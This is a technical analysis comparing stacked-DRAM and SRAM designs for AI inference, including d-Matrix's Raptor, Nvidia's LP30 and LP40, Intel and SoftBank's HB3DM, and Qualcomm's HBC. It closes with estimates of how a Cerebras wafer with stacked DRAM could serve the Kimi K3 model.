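Corsair already had a layer of DRAM silicon under its chips, which d-Matrix used to steady the supply voltage with the capacitors in the DRAM cells. The company then adapted the layer into working memory and built a test chip, Pavehawk, with a 5-nanometre logic die on top of a DRAM die. Pavehawk reached d-Matrix's laboratory in August 2025.

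d-Matrix had used test chips in this way before. Knight reports that two earlier ones proved the connections between chips and the arithmetic in memory, and that d-Matrix then combined both in Corsair, which entered full production in 2026. For the stacked product it is working with Alchip, a Taiwanese chip-design company, according to StorageNewsletter. Raptor is running late, however. In November 2025, SiliconANGLE reported that d-Matrix planned to release it in 2026, but the company now expects the first racks in the fourth quarter of 2027.

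### What the design choices solve

**Heat.** The logic die sits on top of the DRAM, so the cooler touches the hotter die and the processor's heat doesn't pass through the memory, but power has to come up through the DRAM. Putting the CS-6's DRAM on the power-supply side of the wafer would give the same arrangement. d-Matrix says that with one layer of DRAM and no more than 0.5 watts per square millimetre, liquid cooling can keep the memory below 100 °C. A CS-4 wafer has nearly twice that heat density.

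d-Matrix still designed the DRAM to work at 105 °C, where it needs a refresh every 4 milliseconds instead of the 32 that are enough at 85 °C. Small blocks of memory, called banks, keep the cost of this low. Heat also causes more random errors, so Raptor stores error-correction data at the end of each block of cells.

**Bonding.** d-Matrix calls its face-to-face process, with contacts 36 µm apart, cheap and proven, although hybrid bonding would allow many more contacts. The published figures suggest that Raptor doesn't need them. Each DRAM die has 768 working banks, and Digital Citizen gives their size as 5.33 MB, which makes about 4 GB per die. A 32 GB card would therefore need eight dies. (Digital Citizen gives 32 GB as the capacity of a single stack, but the size and number of the banks don't support that.)

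Each bank delivers 32 bytes at a time and must do so about 500 million times per second for the card to reach 100 TB/s, which is a slow rate for a modern chip. If every bank has its own 256 data wires, a die needs about 197,000 wires, which take up about 255 mm² at a spacing of 36 µm. d-Matrix gives Raptor's bandwidth as 32.6 GB/s per square millimetre. This implies dies of about 380 mm², so the wires would fit, with room left for power and control.

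**Matching the banks to the arithmetic units**&nbsp; Each chip has 256 arithmetic units, each with its own channel to three banks. One read of the three banks gives 96 bytes, but a unit takes in data in 128-byte blocks. Reading twice for each block would fetch 192 bytes and waste a third of the bandwidth, or about 33 TB/s per card. d-Matrix instead groups four reads, which give 384 bytes, exactly enough for three blocks.

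Each Raptor die has 840 DRAM banks, including 72 spares to replace faulty ones. If 1% of the banks were faulty, an average die would have about eight bad ones. Switching off a bad bank would leave its channel with two banks instead of three, and one slow channel can delay its whole group of units. Raptor therefore has two levels of switches that shift the connections along, the first past one fault and the second past another, so that every channel keeps three working banks. d-Matrix considers this necessary because throwing away dies after bonding would cost too much.

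**Power.** At 0.37 pJ per bit, moving 100 TB/s between the memory and the logic takes 296 watts. To reduce this, Raptor compares each block of data with the one before and inverts it if that means fewer signals have to change. A marker records which blocks were inverted so that the receiving side can restore them. HBM can use a similar method, but Raptor has no spare wire for the marker, so it stores it with the error-correction data. d-Matrix expects to save 20% of the power, or about 60 watts per card.

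### Measurements and projections

Energy per bit is the main figure supported by measurements. d-Matrix reported 0.35 pJ per bit in January, then a worst case of about 0.4 in March after testing Pavehawk at various voltages and temperatures. The 0.37 given for Raptor lies between the two. d-Matrix can't have measured it on Raptor, which didn't exist yet, although Digital Citizen describes the figure as measured.

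On 10 September, d-Matrix (2026) said it expected Raptor to "tape-out" before the end of the year, meaning that the finished design would go to the manufacturer. The first chips usually come back some months after tape-out, so the performance figures from the August talk must come from simulation or calculation.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per bit on Pavehawk | 0.35 pJ, about 0.4 in the worst case | Measured |
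| Energy per bit on Raptor | 0.37 pJ | Probably derived from Pavehawk |
| Capacity of a Raptor card | 32 GB | Product design |
| Bandwidth of a Raptor card | About 100 TB/s | Target |
| Bandwidth lost to refresh at 105 °C | 1.37% | Projection |
| Speed on Kimi K3, with 32 users | 785 tokens per second per user | Projection |
| Speed on GLM-5.2, with 32 users | 2,121 tokens per second per user | Projection |

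d-Matrix also compares Raptor with Nvidia's Rubin R200, a GPU with HBM4, and some of these comparisons are generous to Raptor. It claims 13.5 times better energy efficiency, based on 2.96 milliwatts per GB/s for Raptor and 40 for the GPU. The second figure equals 5 pJ per bit, the top of the range that d-Matrix gives for HBM4 systems, and it includes energy used within the processor. Elsewhere in the talk, d-Matrix used 2.4 pJ per bit for HBM. That would reduce the advantage to 6.5 times, which is still large.

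d-Matrix also claims about 20 times HBM4's bandwidth per square millimetre, but the advantage per processor is closer to five times. d-Matrix gives HBM4 about 1.5 GB/s per square millimetre. At that rate, a GPU with 20 TB/s would need about 13,000 mm² of silicon, more than 15 times the area of the largest ordinary chip. d-Matrix probably counted every layer of DRAM in the HBM stacks, which lowers HBM's figure because it holds more data.

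### Kimi K3 on a rack of 72 cards

No large model fits on one card, so d-Matrix plans to connect 72 of them:

72 cards × 32 GB = 2,304 GB, or about 2.3 TB

That is enough for Kimi K3's weights, which take up nearly 1.6 TB by the more exact count and leave about 700 GB for users' caches. A request at K3's maximum of about one million tokens needs roughly 15 GB of cache, so about 47 such requests would fit. The 32 users in d-Matrix's projection would fit even if each had a request of that length. But in the same talk, d-Matrix gave an example of 64 users with a million tokens each, whose caches take up about 935 GB. One rack couldn't hold both those caches and K3's weights.

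With 256,000 tokens per request, the rack could hold about 170 requests. The 59 Cerebras wafers needed for K3 can hold about 185, but they fill 20 CS-4 racks. Total memory is similar, at 2.3 TB for d-Matrix and 2.6 TB for Cerebras, but DRAM lets d-Matrix fit it into far less equipment. Cerebras hopes for a similar reduction with the CS-6.

The projected speeds are harder to judge. HotHardware reports 785 tokens per second for K3 and 2,121 for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and presumes that both figures are for a whole rack. d-Matrix's headline claim was about 1,000 tokens per second per user on a "3T class" model with a context of one million tokens. K3 is in that class, with 2.8 trillion weights, but its projected speed is about a fifth lower than the headline figure. HotHardware found surprisingly little other information about Raptor's performance, and no sign of a live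 demonstration.

The memory bandwidth would allow such speeds. At 100 TB/s, a card can read all of its 32 GB in 0.32 milliseconds. If each step produces one token per user, 785 tokens per second leaves 1.27 milliseconds per step, four times as long as the cards would need to read all their memory. Most of that time would have to go into arithmetic and communication between cards. K3 has 93 layers, so each layer gets about 14 microseconds, including any communication. A slow network could therefore keep the cards from reaching the projected speed even if the DRAM performs as planned. Speculative decoding would allow more time per step.

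If Raptor reaches 785 tokens per second, it would be about twice as fast as 16 of Nvidia's current GPUs, on which vLLM measured 370 tokens per second for a single user. It would still be slower than the WSE-3T, for which Cerebras gives 1,000 to more than 2,000 tokens per second on models of several trillion weights.

### Is 32 GB enough?

Raptor's most obvious drawback is its small capacity of 32 GB. In *Даже новейшая HBM4 кажется крайне медленной на этом фоне*, a Russian news report on the talk, MPAK (2026) compares this with 192 GB of HBM4 at 18 TB/s. It calls the difference in capacity huge but adds that the design prioritizes speed. The last column of the table shows how many cards or processors it would take to hold K3's weights alone.

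| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once | Number needed for 1.5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM on a Corsair card | 2 GB | 150 TB/s | 0.013 milliseconds | 750 |
| DRAM on a Raptor card | 32 GB | 100 TB/s | 0.32 milliseconds | 47 |
| HBM4 in MPAK's comparison | 192 GB | 18 TB/s | 10.7 milliseconds | 8 |

d-Matrix's answer is to combine cards. Each one adds bandwidth as well as capacity, so a rack of 72 would have about 7,200 TB/s in total. HotHardware accepts this and doesn't consider the small capacity a serious concern, since d-Matrix designed Raptor for running models and not for training them.

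The Raptor rack suits a customer who wants to run K3 fast for a few dozen people, but is less suited to one who wants to serve as many people as possible. A GB300 rack also has 72 processors, but it has nearly nine times as much memory and could hold about 5,100 K3 requests of 256,000 tokens, compared with 170 for the Raptor rack. Raptor's higher speed would probably make up for only part of the difference.

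Models may also become too large for one rack. At K3's precision, the rack's 2.3 TB holds about 4.3 trillion weights, with no space left for caches. d-Matrix says larger deployments can use several racks, but data would then have to travel between them. More layers of DRAM would also add capacity, and HotHardware mentions up to four. But d-Matrix has given its heat limit only for a single layer, and extra layers would lengthen the path power takes to the logic.

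### Nvidia's network and racks

Much of Raptor's success depends on the connections between cards, which d-Matrix will get from Nvidia. In September, the company announced that it was adopting NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other companies connect their processors through Nvidia's fast NVLink network. Raptor will go into Nvidia's standard MGX racks, with Nvidia's switches and general-purpose processors. Operators could run prefill on Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and decode on Raptor.

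StorageReview's *d-Matrix Raptor XPUs Join NVIDIA MGX Racks Through NVLink Fusion* gives the network's speed as 3.6 TB/s per processor, or 260 TB/s across 72 processors. NVIDIA's own post about the deal gives 3 TB/s per processor. Even the lower figure is ten times the external bandwidth of a WSE-3T wafer, but it is only about 3% of the bandwidth of a Raptor card's own DRAM. Each card would therefore have to keep its share of the weights and exchange mainly intermediate results.

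The fast network matters for K3 in particular. Each of its 93 layers is about 17 GB, so a 32 GB card can hold only one whole layer, and keeping every layer whole would take 21 more cards than the 72 in a rack. d-Matrix would have to split layers between cards, but Xie and colleagues consider splitting them between wafers impractical for Cerebras because the links between its wafers are too slow.

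Neither company has said how many Raptor processors the MGX rack will hold. The 72-card design from the August talk matches the size of Nvidia's largest NVLink group, but the final product could differ. Nvidia also plans to invest in d-Matrix, according to The Information's *Nvidia to Invest in Chip Rival d-Matrix as Its Challengers Choose Partnership*, which cites three people who know about the deal.

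If d-Matrix releases Raptor in 2027 as planned, customers will probably be able to test large models on stacked DRAM before Cerebras ships a CS-6.

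## Stacked-memory plans at Nvidia and other makers

Nvidia will supply the network and racks for Raptor, but it also sells its own SRAM-based inference chip. Analysts expect a later version of that chip to have DRAM bonded to it. Several memory companies are developing DRAM for stacking, and Qualcomm plans to put small processors under the DRAM. Most of these companies are aiming for 2027 to 2030, so Cerebras may well have competitors with stacked DRAM by the time it ships the CS-6.

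### The LP30, an SRAM chip without HBM

In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, an American chip start-up, and hire most of its staff. Groq's language processing units (LPUs) keep weights in SRAM, as Cerebras's wafers do. Nvidia sells the third generation as the Groq 3 LPU, or LP30. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s. It has no HBM. A rack of 256 chips holds 128 GB of SRAM with a total bandwidth of about 40,000 TB/s, plus 12 TB of ordinary DDR5 memory.

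One rack therefore has slightly less bandwidth than a single WSE-3T wafer and about three times as much SRAM, but it uses far more silicon. *Nvidia*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), describes the LP30 as close to the largest chip that manufacturers can print. At that limit of 858 mm² each, the rack's 256 chips would cover 4.8 times the area of a wafer-scale engine. Per square millimetre, the wafer would then have about five times the rack's bandwidth and 1.6 times its SRAM.

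Each LP30 can exchange 2.5 TB/s with other LPUs, counting both directions, about eight times the external bandwidth of an entire WSE-3T. Nvidia can therefore spread one layer of a model over many chips, whereas Cerebras has to keep each layer on one wafer.

Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia presented the first independent test of the rack at Hot Chips. Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, using a 100,000-token context. The fastest public service reached 870. The comparison favours Nvidia, because its private machine handled one request at a time, while the other services were also serving other customers. Gemma is also small enough to fit on 62 LP30 chips, a quarter of a rack, at one byte per weight.

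Kimi K3 would be much harder to fit. The LP30 can't compute with weights smaller than eight bits, according to ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA*. K3's roughly 3 trillion weights would therefore take up 3 TB and need about 6,000 chips, or 24 racks. The LP35, which Nvidia plans for 2027, adds support for Nvidia's four-bit format, NVFP4, which would reduce this to about 12 racks.

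Nvidia sells the LPU racks as an addition to its Rubin GPUs, and doesn't expect customers to run such models on LPUs alone. The two kinds of chip share the work of decode. According to Patel and colleagues, the GPUs handle attention and hold the users' KV caches in their HBM, while the LPUs handle the experts, which need no cache. At every layer, each token travels from a GPU to the LPUs that hold its experts, and the results travel back. To hide the delay, the operator splits the users into small groups, so that the GPUs can work on one group while the LPUs work on another.

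This arrangement frees the SRAM from holding caches, but the experts still have to fit, and they make up 97% of K3's weights. Keeping them all on LP35 chips would take about 12 racks. ServeTheHome describes a cheaper option for speculative decoding, in which the LPUs run only a small draft model and the GPUs run the large one. Patel and colleagues consider it uneconomical to serve tokens in bulk on LPUs alone, though customers may pay a premium for the speed. Cerebras faces much the same trade-off, which the CS-6's DRAM is supposed to ease.

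### What Nvidia has said about the LP40 and Feynman

Nvidia plans another LPU, the LP40, and a new GPU called Feynman for 2028. It presented both at its GTC conference in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). Nvidia announced only a few features, and further details come from Patel and colleagues.

| Chip | Date | What Nvidia has stated | What Patel and colleagues report |
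|---|---|---|---|
| LP35 | 2027 | Support for NVFP4 | Few other changes; Samsung will still make it |
| LP40 | 2028 | Connection through NVLink | DRAM from SK hynix, joined to the chip by hybrid bonding; TSMC will make the chip on a 3-nanometre process |
| Feynman GPU | 2028 | Die stacking and custom HBM | Hybrid bonding with TSMC's SoIC, and TSMC's A16 process |

If the report about the LP40 is right, Nvidia plans much the same change as Cerebras, but on ordinary-sized chips. It could then test each chip and discard the bad ones, as d-Matrix can.

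Patel and colleagues expect the LP40's DRAM to have only slightly less bandwidth than SRAM, which seems optimistic. An LP30 reads its SRAM at about 175 GB/s per square millimetre of chip, while d-Matrix gives 32.6 for Raptor's DRAM. A chip the size of the LP30 with DRAM as fast as Raptor's under its whole area would get about 28 TB/s, less than a fifth of the LP30's SRAM bandwidth, and hybrid bonding alone wouldn't close that gap.

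Even so, one layer of DRAM at Raptor's density would give each chip about 9 GB, 18 times what the LP30 has. A rack of 256 chips would hold about 2.3 TB, enough for K3's weights at four bits.

SK hynix is plausible as the reported supplier because it is already working on DRAM stacked on logic. Tom's Hardware reported from Hot Chips that SK hynix will keep using its solder-based method for the HBM in Nvidia's Rubin generation and introduce hybrid bonding with HBM5. The LP40 might therefore be one of SK hynix's first hybrid-bonded products. A single layer of DRAM would probably be easier to start with than an HBM stack of 16 or more layers.

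Nvidia's Feynman GPU is less similar to the CS-6. *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes the roadmap slide that lists its two memory and packaging features, die stacking and custom HBM. Nvidia hasn't specified whether "die stacking" means placing more logic, extra SRAM or DRAM on the GPU. Logic or SRAM seems more likely than DRAM, since HBM remains the main memory. Nvidia hasn't given a memory capacity either, but Tom's Hardware expects more than 1 TB per GPU package because Rubin Ultra is planned for 2027 with 1 TB.

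Nvidia has given more detail about custom HBM in describing NVHBM, a version it will offer to other chip designers. The memory controller, which schedules reads and writes, normally takes up space on the processor, but NVHBM puts it in the base die at the bottom of the HBM stack. Nvidia promises up to 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E, the next version of HBM, and 15% lower memory power. It also says its future GPUs will use the same technology. That probably includes Feynman, though Nvidia doesn't mention it by name.

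In an example from NVIDIA's technical post, the power saved by NVHBM would make room for up to 15,000 more processors in a one-gigawatt data centre with 2,000-watt processors. Such a site has power for about 500,000 processors, so the saving is about 3% of each processor's power, or 60 watts. If that is 15% of the memory's power, HBM uses about 400 watts per processor. Bonding the DRAM to the processor could save more.

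But NVHBM is a much safer change, because the memory stays away from the hottest part of the processor and Nvidia plans for several memory makers to supply the same standard design.

### HB3DM, a stack of very thin DRAM wafers

Intel and the Japanese company SoftBank are developing a replacement for HBM that joins whole DRAM wafers without solder. SoftBank (2026) announced in February that its subsidiary SAIMEMORY would work with Intel on Z-Angle Memory (ZAM), using methods Intel had tested in a US government research programme. Press reports call the first published design HB3DM. Wang (2026) reports in *Taiwan joins post-HBM memory race with Intel, SoftBank* that two Taiwanese companies, the chipmaker PSMC and the memory designer AP Memory, also took part in a demonstration.

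*Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* describes a stack with one logic layer and eight DRAM layers. The silicon in each DRAM layer is about 3 µm thick, so all eight together contain about 24 µm of silicon, less than a single 30 µm die in the stack that Liu and colleagues simulated. The stack also has no filler between its layers. Both differences should help heat escape, although the insulating and wiring layers still obstruct it.

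The manufacturer first joins the wafers by their insulating surfaces, a process called fusion bonding. It then makes copper vias that run down through the layers and touch metal rings in each one, which avoids the copper-pad joints of hybrid bonding. TrendForce's *PSMC Joins Intel, SAIMEMORY to Demo 9-Layer Via-in-One Architecture* (2026) gives a count of about 13,700 vias per layer, in trenches of 10 by 85 µm. Even if each via had its own trench, the trenches would take up only about 7% of the die.

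TechRadar's *Details of Intel's HBM killer memory tech emerge* points out that eight layers of 1.125 GB make 9 GB, though reports usually give the capacity as 10 GB per module. Wccftech's *Intel's ZAM Memory Threatens HBM's AI Throne* (2026), for example, gives 1.125 GB per layer and 10 GB per stack. The higher figure probably comes from counting the logic layer as a ninth layer of memory.

The widely reported bandwidth of 5.3 TB/s is also a calculation, which multiplies the conference summary's figure of about 0.25 terabits per second (31 GB/s) per square millimetre by the module's area of 171 mm². The result is more than twice the bandwidth of a standard HBM4 stack. TrendForce puts the energy for moving data at less than 0.7 pJ per bit, so a module would use at most 30 watts to move data at full bandwidth. At AMD's figure for HBM, the same traffic would take about 150 watts.

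Raptor has nearly the same bandwidth per square millimetre as HB3DM, with one layer of DRAM instead of eight. HB3DM uses its extra layers for capacity and holds about five times as much data per square millimetre of chip as Raptor. If Cerebras stacked several layers on its wafer in a similar way, it would gain memory capacity but not necessarily bandwidth.

The companies have built and tested a complete nine-layer HB3DM stack. But SoftBank plans prototypes for the fiscal year ending March 2028 and commercial sales in fiscal 2029, and HBM will have improved by then. Mujtaba mentions an HBM4E stack from SK hynix with 48 GB and 4 TB/s. If NVHBM raised that bandwidth by 30%, it would nearly match HB3DM's, with five times the capacity. HB3DM would then have to compete mainly on power.

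For Cerebras, the manufacturing process is probably more useful than the module, although the stack would have to work across an entire engine.

### PieceMakers and Nanya

PieceMakers could have a product sooner, since it plans to ship its DRAM for hybrid bonding in 2027. Until then, its income comes mainly from design fees, according to Downing. Han (2026), in *Backed by Nanya partnership, PieceMakers eyes AI memory upgrade boom*, reported that the company would start trading on Taiwan's Emerging Stock Board on 16 September.

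PieceMakers' main backer, Nanya, agreed to buy up to NT$660 million (about $20 million) of new shares in the company, which would give Nanya a stake of about 38%, TechPowerUp reported. Nanya contributes its DRAM manufacturing process, and PieceMakers contributes its experience with custom designs.

Nanya makes no HBM and has ruled out competing with the large producers in the generations up to HBM4. It is instead developing custom high-bandwidth memory for AI in smaller devices with PieceMakers and two other Taiwanese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nanya to quadruple capital spending* gives the end of 2026 as the target, which may refer to the first finished parts, with regular shipments following in 2027.

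TrendForce reports that Nanya might also stack the first layer of DRAM itself by wafer-on-wafer bonding, while partners design the logic chip. Cerebras would need a similar division of labour if it used a full DRAM wafer, but its finished product would be far larger.

Production capacity wouldn't be the main obstacle. Nanya is building a factory that will eventually process up to 45,000 wafers a month, and plans to start mass production there in the second half of 2027. If every wafer were usable, supplying one DRAM wafer for each of the roughly 17,000 engines in OpenAI's order would take less than two weeks of the factory's full output.

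However, Nanya has little financial need for an unusual customer. About 70% of its shipments are older DDR4 and low-power DDR4 memory, and price increases for that memory account for nearly all of a 684% rise in its revenue.

### Qualcomm, Samsung and Huawei

In June, Qualcomm (2026) announced High Bandwidth Compute (HBC), a technology that would put part of the processor under the memory and leave the rest on a separate chip. *Qualcomm Challenges HBM Dependence in AI Inference* (Carvajal, 2026) describes a small compute die beneath a stack of LPDDR mobile memory, with vias connecting the layers.

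The compute die handles operations that do little arithmetic on each byte they read, such as multiplying by the weights during decode. The main processor does the more complicated work. In July, Qualcomm (2026) explained that this lets computation use the memory's internal bandwidth, even though the external connection is much narrower.

Qualcomm expects to have samples of its first HBC card, the AI250, in mid-2027. The company puts the card's "effective" bandwidth at 133 TB/s, 18 times that of its current AI200. The AI300, planned for 2028, is supposed to reach 54 times the AI200's bandwidth, or about 400 TB/s. According to TechRadar's *Qualcomm High Bandwidth Compute aims to compete with high bandwidth flash*, the first generation has a theoretical capacity of 768 GB, and effective bandwidth isn't directly comparable with HBM's raw bandwidth.

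The effective figure is reasonable for decode as long as the compute dies can do all the multiplication that the weights require, because only small intermediate results then have to leave the stack. If the main processor needs the weights themselves, they have to travel over the slower connection.

The AI250 would have enough memory for three cards to hold K3. But reading all 768 GB at 133 TB/s takes 5.8 milliseconds, so a busy server with full memory would produce at most about 170 tokens per second for each user, unless speculative decoding yielded several tokens per step. Such a card would suit customers who want to serve large models cheaply more than those who now pay Cerebras for speed.

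Qualcomm has test chips but no finished product. Jon Peddie Research's *Qualcomm pushes compute next to memory* reports that the company confirmed a commercial launch in fiscal 2027 and may sell HBC separately from its own processors. Carvajal thinks software could be a harder problem than the hardware, because cloud companies have built their systems around GPUs.

Samsung has shown a more distant concept called zHBM, in which HBM is stacked with the AI processor and customers can add their own circuits in a layer between them. HotHardware's *Samsung's zHBM 3D Memory Concept Forecasts 8X Speed Over HBM5* reports a forecast of eight times the speed of HBM5, which isn't available yet either.

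Huawei is also turning to hybrid bonding because American export controls limit its access to advanced chipmaking. DIGITIMES's *先進製程受阻改攻封裝 華為混合鍵合HBM論文引南韓警惕* (2026) reports that Huawei has developed custom HBM with hybrid bonding and that the ISSCC chip-design conference has accepted its paper. The hybrid bonding appears to be within the memory stack, so the report isn't evidence that Huawei will put DRAM directly on its processors.

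### How the designs compare

The table compares single devices, each a wafer, card, chip or GPU. Its example of a current GPU with HBM is Nvidia's Rubin, which has 288 GB in eight stacks. Borecraft's *Micron is letting TSMC build custom base dies for HBM4E* gives a bandwidth of more than 2.8 TB/s for one of Micron's 36 GB stacks, so eight provide about 22 TB/s.

| Device | Position of the memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once | Date | Status |
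|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-3T wafer | SRAM beside each core | 44 GB | 43,200 TB/s | 1 microsecond | 2026 | Launched in the CS-4 |
| LP30 chip | SRAM on the chip | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 3.3 microseconds | 2026 | In production |
| Raptor card | DRAM under the logic | 32 GB | About 100 TB/s | 0.32 milliseconds | Late 2027 | In design |
| AI250 card | DRAM above small compute dies | 768 GB | 133 TB/s, "effective" | 5.8 milliseconds | Samples in mid-2027 | In development |
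| Rubin GPU | HBM beside the processor | 288 GB | About 22 TB/s | 13 milliseconds | 2026 | In production |
| Feynman GPU | Custom HBM, plus unspecified stacked dies | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown | 2028 | On Nvidia's roadmap |
| CS-6 | SRAM on the wafer, with DRAM stacked on it | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown | After the CS-5 of 2027 | Previewed |

Stacked-DRAM designs differ widely in how fast they can read their whole memory. Raptor should be able to do it 40 times as fast as a Rubin GPU, but Qualcomm's AI250 only about twice as fast, because it has much more memory than Raptor and a similar bandwidth. Even Raptor would take about 300 times as long as the WSE-3T. The CS-6's DRAM will almost certainly be slower than its SRAM, but the announcement doesn't show whether it will be closer to Raptor or to the AI250.

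A chip can also have a short reading time because it has little memory to read. The LP30 reads its entire memory 4,000 times as fast as a Rubin GPU reads its own, partly because it has less than a five-hundredth of the capacity. Reading times matter most for busy servers, since generating a token for a single user of K3 requires reading only a small part of the weights.

When a model occupies several devices, the total read time also depends on whether they read at the same time or in turn. The 62 LP30 chips that hold Gemma 4 31B can read the whole model in about 3 microseconds if they read at once, but would need about 200 microseconds in turn. In Cerebras's pipeline, the wafers read in turn for any one token. With SRAM this hardly matters, because reading 59 full wafers would add only about 60 microseconds per token.

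The speed of reading DRAM could matter a great deal. Suppose K3 filled the DRAM of two CS-6 wafers and a busy server had to read all of it at each step. If each wafer took as long as a Raptor card to read its memory, the two together would need 0.64 milliseconds per token, which allows each user more than 1,000 tokens per second. If they took as long as an AI250, they would need nearly 12 milliseconds, and each user would get fewer than 90 tokens per second.

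## What a wafer with stacked DRAM could hold and how fast it could run

Cerebras hasn't published a capacity, bandwidth or speed for the CS-6, so the estimates below are independent. They scale figures for other stacked designs up to the 46,225 mm² of a wafer-scale engine, then use the results to calculate how Kimi K3 would run on such a wafer. They assume the cores, SRAM and network of today's WSE-3T. The CS-6 will probably have a newer processor, so the estimates are more useful for showing which design choices matter than for predicting its speed.

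### Capacity and bandwidth at wafer size

K3 needs 59 wafers today, and a tenfold reduction would leave six. Each would then have to hold 250 GB of the 1.5 TB of weights in Chieng's example, or 260 GB by the more exact count. Each would need about 430 GB to match the 59 wafers' total memory of 2.6 TB.

One layer of DRAM could probably hold the weights. At the density that Wccftech reports for Intel and SoftBank's HB3DM, 1.125 GB for every 171 mm², one layer across a whole wafer would hold:

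(46,225 ÷ 171) × 1.125 GB ≈ 304 GB

Raptor's DRAM is denser. The bandwidth figures in ServeTheHome's account imply that a card's 32 GB takes up about 3,070 mm². At that density, a wafer would hold about 480 GB, more than the total memory of the 59 wafers.

Bandwidth scales in the same way. At HB3DM's 31 GB/s per square millimetre, a whole wafer would deliver 1,440 TB/s, one-thirtieth of the WSE-3T's SRAM bandwidth. The table also includes the patent application by Keeth and colleagues and two designs that exist only in simulations or models.

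| Basis of the estimate | DRAM on one wafer | Bandwidth on one wafer | How many times faster the SRAM is |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB3DM, one layer | 304 GB | 1,440 TB/s (full stack) | 30 |
| Keeth and colleagues, one layer | 336 GB | 336 TB/s | 129 |
| Raptor, one layer | 480 GB | 1,510 TB/s | 29 |
| Chip simulated by Liu and colleagues, one layer of eight | 1,380 GB | 690 TB/s (full stack) | 63 |
| 3D DRAM modelled by Davies and colleagues, number of layers not stated | 2,080 GB | 1,730 TB/s | 25 |

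The two largest capacities are assumed figures for designs that nobody has built. They still show that Raptor trades a lot of capacity for bandwidth. Liu and colleagues assume nearly three times as much DRAM per layer as Raptor has, but their eight layers together would deliver less than half of Raptor's bandwidth per square millimetre.

The DRAM would lose some area to power connections, spare blocks and the strips between fields. At HB3DM's density, K3's weights would no longer fit in one layer if that loss exceeded about 15%. Two layers would provide enough room. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* reports that, according to its industry partners, a mature process can already stack four layers.

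Six wafers, each with one DRAM layer at HB3DM's density, would have about 530 GB of DRAM and SRAM left for KV caches after loading the weights. They could hold the caches for about 146 requests of 256,000 tokens each, compared with 185 on the present 59 wafers. At Raptor's density, the six wafers could hold about 440.

Power could limit the bandwidth before the connections do. At Raptor's 0.37 pJ per bit, moving 1,500 TB/s takes 4.4 kilowatts, about a tenth of what a CS-4 wafer draws. TrendForce's upper limit for HB3DM, 0.35 watts per square millimetre, would come to 16 kilowatts across the wafer. The higher estimate by Keeth and colleagues gives 24 to 35 kilowatts. If that estimate is more accurate, Cerebras couldn't run the DRAM at full bandwidth for long unless the processor used much less power than the WSE-3T does.

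### Two layouts for the weights

The rest of these estimates assume 1,500 TB/s per wafer. How much of it one token can use depends on where the software puts each layer of the model. In the designs studied by Liu and colleagues and in *DeepStack*, cores have direct access only to the DRAM stacked above them. A layer stored in one corner of the wafer can therefore use only that corner's connections. If f is the share of a wafer's memory that serves one layer, then:

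time per token ≥ active bytes ÷ (f × bandwidth)

The active bytes are the bytes of weights that one token uses, about 136 GB for K3. SemiAnalysis gives 104 billion active weights for K3. About 49 billion of them belong to the experts chosen for the token, and at four bits each, plus scale factors, they take up 26 GB. The other 55 billion are in parts that every token uses, such as attention and the two "shared" experts in nearly every layer. Moonshot left most of these parts at higher precision, and at two bytes per weight they take up 110 GB. If all 104 billion weights were stored at four bits, they would take up 52 GB.

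In a whole-wafer layout, the software would spread every layer evenly over all of its wafer's DRAM, and all the cores would work on one layer at a time. The share f is then 1. Reading the weights would take 91 microseconds in total, which would allow a single user 11,000 tokens per second. A token passes through the six wafers in turn and only one wafer works on it at any moment, so the calculation uses the bandwidth of one wafer rather than all six combined.

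A regional layout would give each layer its own part of a wafer, which is closer to Cerebras's current practice of mapping layers to regions and running them as a pipeline. With 93 layers on six wafers, each wafer holds 15.5 layers on average, so f is about 1/15.5. Reading the weights then takes 1.4 milliseconds, and the ceiling falls to 710 tokens per second. Meanwhile, the rest of the wafer's DRAM can serve other requests but can't speed up this one.

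Using fewer wafers causes this slowdown. On 59 wafers, each layer has a whole wafer or half of one to itself. On six wafers, each layer has a much smaller share of the connections to memory, and the memory is slower. If Cerebras compressed all the active weights to four bits, the regional ceiling would rise to about 1,900 tokens per second, but the model might lose some accuracy.

### The cost of communication across the wafer

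The whole-wafer layout requires more communication. Each core multiplies by the weights above it, which gives only part of each sum. The network has to add up the parts from many cores and send the totals back out before the next operation can start. Davies and colleagues assume three such exchanges per layer, and 0.8 microseconds for each on a wafer designed to make them fast:

93 layers × 3 exchanges × 0.8 µs ≈ 223 µs

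That is more than twice as long as reading the weights. Cerebras puts the total bandwidth of the WSE-3T's network at 53.5 petabytes per second, but more bandwidth wouldn't help much here because the messages are small and most of the delay comes from the distance they travel.

*Near-Optimal Wafer-Scale Reduce* (Luczynski, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) studied these exchanges on a CS-2, where data can move from one core to the next in a single clock cycle. If the WSE-3T works the same way and its 900,000 cores form a square, each side is about 949 cores long. A trip from a corner to the centre and back crosses about 1,900 cores, which takes 0.68 microseconds at 2.8 gigahertz. So 0.8 microseconds is already close to the minimum.

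Real exchanges can be much slower. Cerebras's existing software added numbers along a row of cores by passing a running total from each core to its neighbour. According to Luczynski and colleagues' formula, this takes about six cycles per core, or 2 microseconds for a row of 949. Their own methods were up to 3.27 times as fast as Cerebras's. *Disruptive Changes in Field Equation Modeling* (2022) gives about 6.5 microseconds for two sums across an earlier wafer. If each exchange took half that time, communication would add 0.9 milliseconds per token, and the whole-wafer layout would reach only about 1,000 tokens per second.

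A region with 1/15.5 of the wafer's area is about a quarter as wide, so its exchanges should take about a quarter as long. The table uses the faster figure for a whole wafer, 0.8 microseconds, and 0.2 microseconds for a region. It also includes six crossings between wafers, one of which returns the new token to the start.

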